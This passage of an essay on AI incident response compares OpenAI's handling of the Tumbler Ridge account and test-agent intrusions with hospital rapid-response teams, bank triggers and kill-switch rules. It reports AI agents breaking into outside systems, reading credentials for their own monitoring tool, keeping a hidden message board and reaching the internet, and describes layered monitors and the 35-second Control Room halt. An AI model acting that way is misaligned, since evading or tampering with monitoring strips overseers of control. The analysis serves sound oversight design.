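On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice-president of global policy explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

After OpenAI's software flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary adds that newer criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, which reviewers had presumably looked for before.

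OpenAI detected the warning, and within a month it reached people with the power to act. They chose to ban the attacker's account, which could not prevent the harm. A ban keeps someone from misusing ChatGPT, but it leaves that person as dangerous as before and makes it harder for the company to notice if things get worse. OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders also missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

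OpenAI says it would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current criteria. It began revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. If that work came before the killings, as the wording suggests, the account was already in OpenAI's files when the rule changed. O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking accounts banned under the old rule. Rechecking borderline decisions whenever a company lowers its referral threshold would be a fairly easy precaution.

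O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular reviews of the flagging software's thresholds. OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the account deserves some caution, because the company made it after the killings, to ministers demanding action. The claim does not show that the reviewers were careless in 2025. A referral also might not have saved anyone, since that depends on what the police could lawfully have done. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Tom's Hardware.

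### Should companies refer more users to the police?

The argument for referring more users to the police is that an attack can kill many people, so even a small chance of preventing one justifies a lot of wasted police time. The police may also have other information, such as an earlier complaint or a gun licence. An officer who knows the family might be alarmed by a conversation that a reviewer in California found ambiguous.

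The privacy argument begins with how rare attackers are. In an invented example, 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will commit a serious attack within a year. Software flags 90 of the attackers and one in every 10,000 other users.

| | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone the software flags | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
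| Refer only those whom human reviewers still suspect | 60 | about 500 | 11% |

The table assumes that reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and, by mistake, a third of the attackers. Their review reduces the number of harmless people police would have to investigate for each attacker from more than 500 to about eight. Many people would accept eight, at least if the police response were gentle. O'Leary gives no figures for OpenAI's referrals or false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell which row OpenAI's system resembles.

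A mistaken referral wastes police time and may send armed officers to the home of somebody who is in a mental health crisis or was only writing fiction. Users who expect this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then the company loses both the warning and the chance to direct them to help. Referral is also riskier in countries where the police jail dissidents, because a government can call almost any protest a threat of violence.

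Supporters of referral can reply that people already accept limits on confidentiality. Since a 1976 court ruling, for example, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients and knows them, whereas a company's reviewer reads a stranger's messages out of context. OpenAI's use of mental health experts for difficult cases reduces that difference but doesn't remove it.

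Both sides tend to overlook a problem with the word "imminent". The attack in Tumbler Ridge came more than seven months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew it was coming would have had to conclude in June 2025 that it was not imminent. An imminence test suits a decision to send officers immediately, but it is a poor test for milder responses, such as a welfare check or a second review a month later. These do less harm when the warning is false, so they make sense at a lower probability. O'Leary still describes the referral standard as an "imminent and credible risk". If the June 2025 account would meet that standard, OpenAI must now be interpreting "imminent" loosely, and it would be better to publish a separate standard for threats that are credible but not immediate.

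### Where the days went

In the table below, recognition means the point at which people able to act understood what had happened.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | about 26 May 2026 | 18 June 2026 | June 2025 |
| Sign to recognition | 55 days | up to 55 days | under a month for the rule-breaking; the danger only after the killings |
| Recognition to action | none; staff began stopping tests a day earlier | up to 43 days until the portal closed | under a month, for the ban |
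| Recognition to notification | same day | 29 days to the email, 34 to the cyber agency | at least 225 days from the ban until police heard |
| Sign to harm | 46 days | none | at least 225 days |
| Step that failed | deliver, decide | detect, deliver | decide |

Faster detection would have helped most with the Medicare portal, where nobody noticed the break-in for up to 55 of the 89 days before the cyber agency heard about it. But if OpenAI had spotted it the day it happened and then responded the same way, the agency would still have waited 34 days. In the Hugging Face case, the company had six weeks to act on what its staff had seen. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the same reviewers would have applied the same threshold to an earlier flag.

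Like OpenAI's models, those of Anthropic, Meta and Google have broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, as Sabin reports, and Google did so later. All three companies learned of the attacks only afterwards, according to DT Next. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed both the mistake and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

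Weak detection during tests is therefore a problem across the industry. It is less clear whether other companies have also ignored signs that their staff had already seen. Neither Sabin nor DT Next describes anyone at Anthropic, Google or Meta noticing an early sign and letting a test continue, but OpenAI's failure is known largely because the company published a dated account of its own response. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic, told the Times that the incidents were "in some sense" specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that other AI companies were not much better.

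## Does adding a response team to a monitoring system improve results?

Hospitals can study response teams far more systematically than armies or AI companies because they see many similar emergencies. Patients on general wards often show signs of trouble, such as a racing pulse or low blood pressure, for several hours before their hearts stop. Nurses who take measurements every four hours can easily miss these signs. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which nurses missed more than 90% of the episodes when a patient's blood oxygen stayed low for a full hour.

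Many hospitals combine a patient's measurements into a score. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) runs from 0 to 20 and covers breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and alertness, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026). When the score or a single measurement passes a threshold, staff can call a *rapid response team*, usually doctors and nurses trained in intensive care.

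Doctors divide such a system into two halves, named after the nerves that carry signals to and from the brain. The *afferent limb* monitors patients, identifies those in danger and calls the team. The *efferent limb* is the team that responds. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures in hospitals with response teams to the afferent limb, but these include cases in which a nurse saw the danger and did not call anyone.

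### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the first randomised trial of these teams. The investigators assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Staff at the 12 hospitals had four months of preparation, with lectures, videos and a list of calling criteria attached to their ID badges. The investigators then counted emergencies for six months.

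| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Patients with any of these three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in harm was statistically significant. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only about 30%. This figure leaves out patients who met the criteria and recovered on the ward, perhaps because the team came, so the overall share of missed calls may have been lower than 70%.

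A response team can help only the patients it is called to. If staff called it for 30% of the patients who would otherwise come to harm, the team would have to save every one of them to reduce harm by 30%. MERIT was designed to detect a reduction of that size, so it would probably have missed the benefit of a good team that saved fewer.

Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, think MERIT most likely got this result because it was too small. Emergencies were rarer and hospitals varied more than expected, so detecting a 30% reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals. Some cardiac arrest teams in the comparison hospitals may also have been doing much the same job as the new teams. MERIT therefore leaves open whether response teams help, but it shows that a hospital can create a team and train its staff without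 getting them to call it reliably.

Longer preparation may help. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. That is 5.6 times MERIT's rate, though patients recovering from major surgery probably need more calls than the average patient. Fewer of the hospital's patients died, but the study covered only one hospital.

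### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, built a system that depends much less on busy ward staff. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it works:

1. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying there or needing an unplanned move to intensive care.
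2. If the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the patient's records.
3. The remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor decides on treatment, and the remote nurses check that staff follow the procedure.

The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients of their own. Ward staff do not see the scores, so they avoid most of the false alarms. This arrangement makes a low threshold practical. At a risk of 8%, 23 out of 25 patients will not deteriorate within 12 hours, but the first response is only a nurse reading a chart.

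Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and his colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 stays in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the hospital did not yet have the system. In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjusting for differences between patients and for trends over time, they estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). This would amount to about 520 fewer deaths a year.

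Better detection alone probably does not explain the results, since the score caught only 49% of deteriorations. But Kaiser chose the order of hospitals mostly for practical reasons, not at random, and the researchers could not identify what clinicians did differently after an alert. They found no important differences in the treatments patients received and could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

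A newer study found a similar effect at 11 hospitals that sent automated alerts to rapid response teams, where deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). The result again combines the effects of the alerts and the teams.

### What stood behind each alert?

Recent studies have tested alerts backed by very different responses. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports the results of SCREEN, a randomised trial of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied a system at Stanford Hospital in California in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display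 of patients' changing risk in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. Khanna and colleagues gave 798 surgical patients the same wearable monitors but showed staff the readings and routine alerts for only about half of them.

| Study | Response behind the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Trained nurses and doctors had to acknowledge and document each alert | Fewer hospital deaths within 90 days; more blood tests and fluids |
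| Gallo and colleagues | Nurse and doctor met and went through a checklist, but did not have to act | Fewer emergencies and intensive care transfers; no clear change in deaths |
| Khanna and colleagues | Alert went to the nurse's phone, then to other nurses and a manager if unanswered | About 30 minutes less low blood oxygen over 48 hours; no significant change in recorded treatments or deaths |
| Keim-Malpass and colleagues | Staff saw the display and received education about it | No improvement |

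The table gives some support to the idea that an alert works better when someone is required to act on it. But SCREEN, the only one of the four studies to find fewer deaths, had no dedicated team to respond to its alerts. It relied on ward staff, who knew what to do because sepsis has standard first steps. SCREEN was also much larger than the other three, with about 60,000 patients according to the medical journal NEJM, so it could detect a smaller effect on deaths.

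Escobar and his colleagues also review two older studies with mixed results. In a 2014 randomised trial, Marin Kollef and colleagues sent alerts directly to a rapid response team. Patients left hospital sooner, but no fewer died. In 2019, Armando Bedoya and colleagues reported that automated NEWS alerts had changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions. Nurses had largely ignored the alerts because there were too many. A dedicated team does not guarantee better results, and an alert can sometimes help without one.

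Reviews that combine many studies are also inconclusive. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, found 28 randomised trials of hospital monitoring, but only six were similar enough to include in the main comparison of deaths. Compared with usual care, the odds ratios for death were 0.91 with rule-based alerts, 1.22 with predictive models and 0.70 with continuous monitoring. All three estimates were compatible with a large benefit or a serious harm, and the reviewers had very low confidence in them.

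Scott and colleagues were more favourable to NEWS, finding that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with it across 11 studies. However, 17 of the 20 studies in their review compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, with no comparison hospital. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, so a study like these might have credited a new team with improvements that would have happened anyway.

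### Separating the alert from the response

A trial needs four groups to separate the effect of an alert from the effect of a response team. The invented figures below are deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

| | Usual response | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| No new alert | 100 | 94 |
| New alert | 98 | 80 |

The alert alone prevents two deaths and the team alone prevents six, but together they prevent 20, which is 12 more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding a team therefore prevents six deaths on a ward without the alert and 18 on a ward with it.

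MERIT and the Kaiser study mainly compared the first group with the last, so neither can separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the team. Khanna and colleagues and Keim-Malpass and colleagues kept the response roughly the same and varied what staff could see, which isolates the effect of the alert. To isolate the effect of the team, researchers would have to give every ward the same alert and randomly choose which wards get a team. None of the studies described here did that, so there is still no direct answer to whether adding a team to an existing alert saves lives.

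Even a randomised trial can give misleading results if staff do not keep patients in their assigned groups. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to remove 11% of patients from their analysis because clinicians had moved them into or out of beds with the display. According to Yin and colleagues, staff preferred to put patients who seemed sicker in those beds, which could have hidden a benefit from the display.

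When hospitals cannot randomise patients, they can introduce a system on different wards in a random order. SCREEN's software calculated alerts on every ward from the start but kept them hidden, then revealed them on five more wards every two months. This let the researchers compare wards with and without visible alerts during the same months. Gallo and colleagues instead compared patients whose highest risk score was just below 65, the alert threshold, with those just above it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the alert. The estimated reduction in emergencies was 10.4 percentage points, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 20.1. The method also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting.

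Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they ignored is much less reliable. A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), found cardiac arrests in 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert and in 2.07% of the rest. The response may have helped, but staff chose which patients to see, and a patient whose heart stopped before anyone came could be counted as having had no response. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a randomised trial of such an alert.

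The results also depend on which outcome is measured. A transfer to intensive care can mean that a patient got worse or that staff acted in time. Yin and colleagues describe a trial, CONCERN, in which monitoring led to more unexpected transfers but a lower risk of death. Most of the harm counted in MERIT was unplanned intensive care admissions, which a good team might prevent for some patients and cause for others. AI companies would face the same problem if they counted halted tests as failures, because a better response team might halt more tests.

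### What carries over to AI monitoring?

The most useful lesson from hospitals is to measure whether each alert gets a response. MERIT's missing calls resemble OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its hacking test continue, because in both cases people had signs of danger and no response began. An AI company can record who received each alert and how long they took to act or, if they did nothing, why, just as a hospital can record the time from an alert to a bedside visit.

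Kaiser's division of work would also suit AI monitoring. Reviewers could filter alerts, call a responder who has no competing duties, and check afterwards that the responder acted. Making the call compulsory may help too, since *Emergency critical care* cites a review in which established, dedicated teams with mandatory activation reported the best results.

But an AI model, unlike a patient, might conceal what it is doing or interfere with the monitor. OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool before staff stopped them in July. A hospital can use data from past patients to estimate how many deteriorations its score will miss. A similar estimate would be much less dependable for a model that behaves differently when it expects somebody to notice.

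Hospital teams also know many of the treatments they will need. In a Portuguese study cited in *Emergency critical care*, teams often gave fluids or helped patients breathe, and half of their visits lasted 35 minutes or less. Stopping one AI agent may be just as quick, but stopping all its copies can be harder, as OpenAI found in July. Companies have even less experience repairing the damage after an agent breaks into someone else's systems.

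Even hospitals, which have enough emergencies to count, struggle to measure the effect of a response. Yin and colleagues calculated that trials of continuous monitoring would need about 8,300 patients to detect a 20% reduction in deaths, but the relevant trials had included only 927. Serious AI incidents are far too rare for such a comparison, and they are not independent when agents share information or run on the same model.

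Minor alerts are more common than disasters, so a company could send half of them at random to a dedicated responder and the other half to its usual on-call staff. It could then compare how quickly each group stopped activity that broke the rules and how often each stopped harmless work. This would test the responder's effect directly, because both groups would receive the same kind of alert. It would not show how well the responder would handle a rare disaster, which the company would have to judge from drills and detailed accounts of real incidents.

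## How can a response be authorised before the alarm?

Even a responder with no other duties loses time if somebody else has to grant permission first. To avoid this delay, the people involved can debate permission in advance and write down what they decide. Diplomats sometimes do this with treaties. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, gives the example of an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which are warming gases used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree, which helped them move fairly quickly to the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The institute argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis.

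A draft treaty still needs signatures on the day, whereas a pre-authorised response does not.

### The parts of a rule

Many organisations have a policy such as "staff should escalate serious concerns promptly", which leaves almost everything undecided. A usable rule has eight parts. The table shows an example for the invented payments agent that queued transfers to the wrong accounts.

| Part | Rule for the payments agent |
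|---|---|
| Trigger | Ten queued transfers to accounts the company has never paid |
| Evidence required | The bank's own list of queued transfers; nobody has to show that they are wrong |
| Action | Suspend the agent and hold the queue |
| Person entitled to act | The engineer on duty, or a deputy after five minutes without an answer |
| Time limit | 20 minutes from the alert |
| Default action | Software holds the queue |
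| Notification | The finance director and the bank, as soon as the queue is on hold |
| Conditions for resuming | Somebody outside the payments team has checked each new account, and the finance director agrees |

The evidence should come from the bank because a faulty agent might misreport its own transfers. The standard of proof also has to be low, because proving that the transfers were wrong could easily take the engineer longer than the time budget allows.

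The finance director can still release the money but can no longer delay the halt. Such a rule is often hard to agree on because someone has to give up that kind of discretion, and it is much easier to negotiate in a quiet month than during an alarm while the director is on a plane.

People tend to forget to set conditions for resuming work after a halt. Every halt creates pressure to end it, and if nobody has written down who may do that, the decision tends to fall to whoever most wants the work to continue. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 while the leaders in charge still did not know about the agents' message board. They might have learned about it if someone had been required to explain everything the responders had found before the tests could restart.

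### Triggers that wait for harm

Choosing a trigger is harder when the harm would happen out of sight. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria sort incidents into three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

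The first two criteria remove incidents that AI did not cause and those in excluded fields, such as military use. The third requires immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet, if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the developer loses control of a model. The remaining criteria cover patterns across incidents, the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, permanent damage and near misses.

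The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Most AI law still requires reporting only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm. A developer may see the weights leave its servers, but it cannot see what the thief does with them, so it cannot observe the harm that would trigger its duty to report.

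Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One discard was a credible sign of danger that nobody had escalated, the same kind of failure as at Tumbler Ridge. Discarding it may be right for an international body, since one country's police could have dealt with it, but national and company rules then need lower triggers of their own. Because the researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, the exercise is better for finding gaps in the logic than for predicting how the criteria would perform in practice.

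It did find gaps. In one case, a chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. No single image would have met the severity threshold, and the case escalated only because the fourth criterion groups incidents with a common cause. Some harms, such as the psychological effects of long conversations with chatbots, have no clear beginning. For these, the researchers suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

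### Which responses should be automatic?

A single rule can contain several responses of increasing severity, with the cheaper ones starting on weaker evidence. For an AI agent under test, the steps might look like this:

| Response | Damage if the alarm is false | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records and send them to a reviewer | A few minutes of reading | Software |
| Freeze one agent | One delayed task | Software |
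| Pause the whole test | Perhaps a day's delay | Responder, or software if nobody answers |
| Stop every copy of the model | Weeks of lost research, or customers without a service | Senior manager on call |
| Delete the model | Permanent loss | Executives, after a review |

Automation suits urgent responses that do little damage if the alarm is false and that a person can reverse afterwards. Urgency matters because a person's judgement is usually worth having when there is time for it. The Bay Area's trains may get 50 seconds of warning before an earthquake, which is too short for anyone to deliberate usefully. An executive who has a week to decide whether to delete a model should take the week to consider it.

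Responses that are urgent but hard to reverse are difficult to authorise in advance, but some can be split into steps. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer immediately and decide later whether to cancel it. Chatham House recommends that developers build in both "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it produces particular dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which pause or shut down the whole system. Circuit breakers are generally better suited to automation because they interrupt less.

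OpenAI has arranged its monitoring in similar layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer consists of cheap detectors tuned to miss less, even if they raise more false alarms. An AI reviewer examines what they flag, and another agent investigates anything the reviewer finds suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears, which gives the company some idea of what that layer misses. Activity from its most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewer.

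### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts, which the company adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring is compulsory when models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, a stronger model, it covers all tool use.

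Under the new rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as a "false" alert. The staff in June correctly traced the alert to a hacking test and let the test run, even though the danger was real. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. could easily make the same mistake under the new rule, so OpenAI should tell responders that an alert is not false just because they can explain it.

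Several parts of the rule were unfinished when OpenAI published its technical report on the intrusion:

| Part | In place | Still being built |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Likely violation of a critical security boundary | A scale of severity, with a response for each level |
| Evidence required | Conclusive evidence to carry on | |
| Action | Pause; responders may also end the experiment | Tools to find and halt tests across the company |
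| Person entitled to act | The teams that receive the page | Clearer decision rights |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | |
| Default action | Pause, if staff respond but remain unsure | Automatic termination if nobody responds |
| Notification | Page to staff | Who coordinates notice to affected outsiders |
| Conditions for resuming | | Who approves a restart |

The most serious gap was that the rule had no default action. Until OpenAI built automatic termination, a test would continue if nobody answered the page.

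OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with a system, announced in November, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. Monitoring software can order a stop without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests by default. OpenAI now also halts work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

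These steps should fit comfortably within the warning time available in a case like July's. In OpenAI's replay of the July activity, the new monitors gave more than 30 hours' warning of the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced training at least every 30 minutes. With up to 30 more minutes to issue an alert, 30 to rule on it and 35 seconds to stop, the total is a little over an hour and a half. However, the times for checking and issuing an alert are only targets.

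The system did less well in a more realistic test on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Detection and review were far quicker than in July, but containment had failed again and OpenAI was relying on the response to make up for it.

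The value of such a rule depends on how many needless pauses it causes. Suppose a company gets 50 severe alerts a month, of which one is real. Within 30 minutes, staff rule out four-fifths of the 49 false alerts, which leaves about ten needless pauses. At $20,000 each, these cost $200,000 a month, so the rule pays for itself if it averts more than that in expected harm. If a pause would avert 80% of the harm from the one real alert, that harm has to be only $250,000 for the rule to break even.

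The conclusion depends on how much a pause costs. If each pause idles a huge training run at a cost of $500,000, the rule must prevent about $5 million in losses a month to be worthwhile. Faster investigation helps, because clearing 90% of the false alerts in time instead of 80% would halve the needless pauses. The company could also remove the 30-minute wait by pausing first and investigating afterwards. This would add 39 short pauses a month, which at $5,000 each would cost another $195,000. That makes sense for an agent that is already inside somebody else's network, but probably not for one that has only tried to visit a forbidden website.

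### A bank that passed the test

American bank regulators have worked under a trigger-and-action rule for more than 30 years. In the 1980s, supervisors repeatedly gave failing savings institutions more time, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that ties mandatory steps to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The system, known as prompt corrective action, uses several ratios, and the table shows the simplest one for each category.

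| Category | Capital | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must take further steps, such as making the bank raise capital or sell itself |
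| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure or government control, normally within 90 days |

Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until it collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

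The trigger measured the wrong thing, but a better trigger alone would not have been enough, because a rule that allows 45 days for a plan cannot stop a two-day run. The rule would have had to require action on the bond losses or the large uninsured deposits months earlier, while the bank still looked healthy.

Bank supervisors had seen some of the problems. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But those findings triggered no mandatory action. Supervisors could choose how to respond, and they kept discussing improvements with the bank's managers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in 2011 that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble, and recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers.

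An earlier trigger would also have caused problems. American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their bonds at the end of 2022, and most of those banks survived. Forcing all of them to raise capital or sell bonds at once might have started the panic that the rule was meant to prevent. The first step would therefore have had to be mild, such as requiring banks to plan how they would meet sudden withdrawals.

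### Snapback

A provision known as "snapback" allowed UN sanctions on Iran to be restored by default. A country in the 2015 nuclear agreement could start the process by notifying the Security Council of serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones because it required no further resolution.

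Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits on enriched uranium in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. Washington tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that a country outside the agreement had no right to do so. Britain, France and Germany, which did have that right, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the provision was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A resolution to keep sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also won four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

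The default worked as its drafters had intended, but it covered only one step. Somebody still had to start the process, and the three European governments waited six years, partly because they hoped to save the agreement. Governments also had to carry out the sanctions afterwards. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return as legally invalid, which left a large gap in enforcement. The equivalent for an AI company would be a rule that halts a test automatically once a manager declares an emergency. The rule would prevent arguments about whether to halt, but the manager might still be reluctant to declare the emergency.

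### When the alarm is false

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what the signals meant. He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would surely have involved more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been about 50% confident. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

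A rule to launch unless staff could prove the alert false within ten minutes would have started a nuclear war that night. Such a rule has the same form as OpenAI's. Some specialists doubt that the world came so close to war, because Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But that account also depends on people being free to wait, and pre-authorisation deliberately removes some of that freedom.

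Automatic responses to false signals have killed people in peacetime. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off the software repeatedly, the pilots could not regain control, and a total of 346 people died. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, activates only once per event and always leaves the pilots able to counter it by pulling back on the controls.

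Requiring two signals before responding reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. Suppose each of two independent detectors catches 90% of real events and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% of harmless cases, but the pair catches only 81% of real events. The extra misses are worth accepting when the response could kill people, but not when it would only freeze a single test agent.

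The best reply to the objection is that the default should be whichever option people can undo. A missile officer in doubt should therefore wait, and a company with an agent loose in its network should pause. A missile cannot be recalled, whereas a needless pause costs some money and annoys some researchers. Petrov's decision thus supports pausing AI tests by default, since both choices let people change course later.

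But some systems have no safe way to stop. An AI agent that defends a hospital's network or balances a power grid may do more harm by stopping than by continuing to work badly. Such a system needs a simpler backup that can take over, and until it has one, a person should probably decide whether to stop it. Control Room avoids most of this problem because it covers research. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models its customers use.

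An attacker can also exploit a safe default. Anyone who can disable Control Room can stop OpenAI's research, and a rival or a disgruntled employee might want to. OpenAI evidently prefers that risk to the risk of models running without a way to stop them, which seems right for research. The choice would be harder for a service that a billion people use.

People may also change their behaviour when they see a trigger approaching. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices had dropped, investors hurried to sell before the next halt. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. Researchers whose work is about to reach a pause threshold could rush to finish, or split a test into pieces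 that each stay below the threshold.

### What happens at a company's danger threshold?

AI companies' safety frameworks apply the same idea to whole models over weeks or months. The trigger is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the response is some combination of stronger safeguards, a delayed release and a pause in development.

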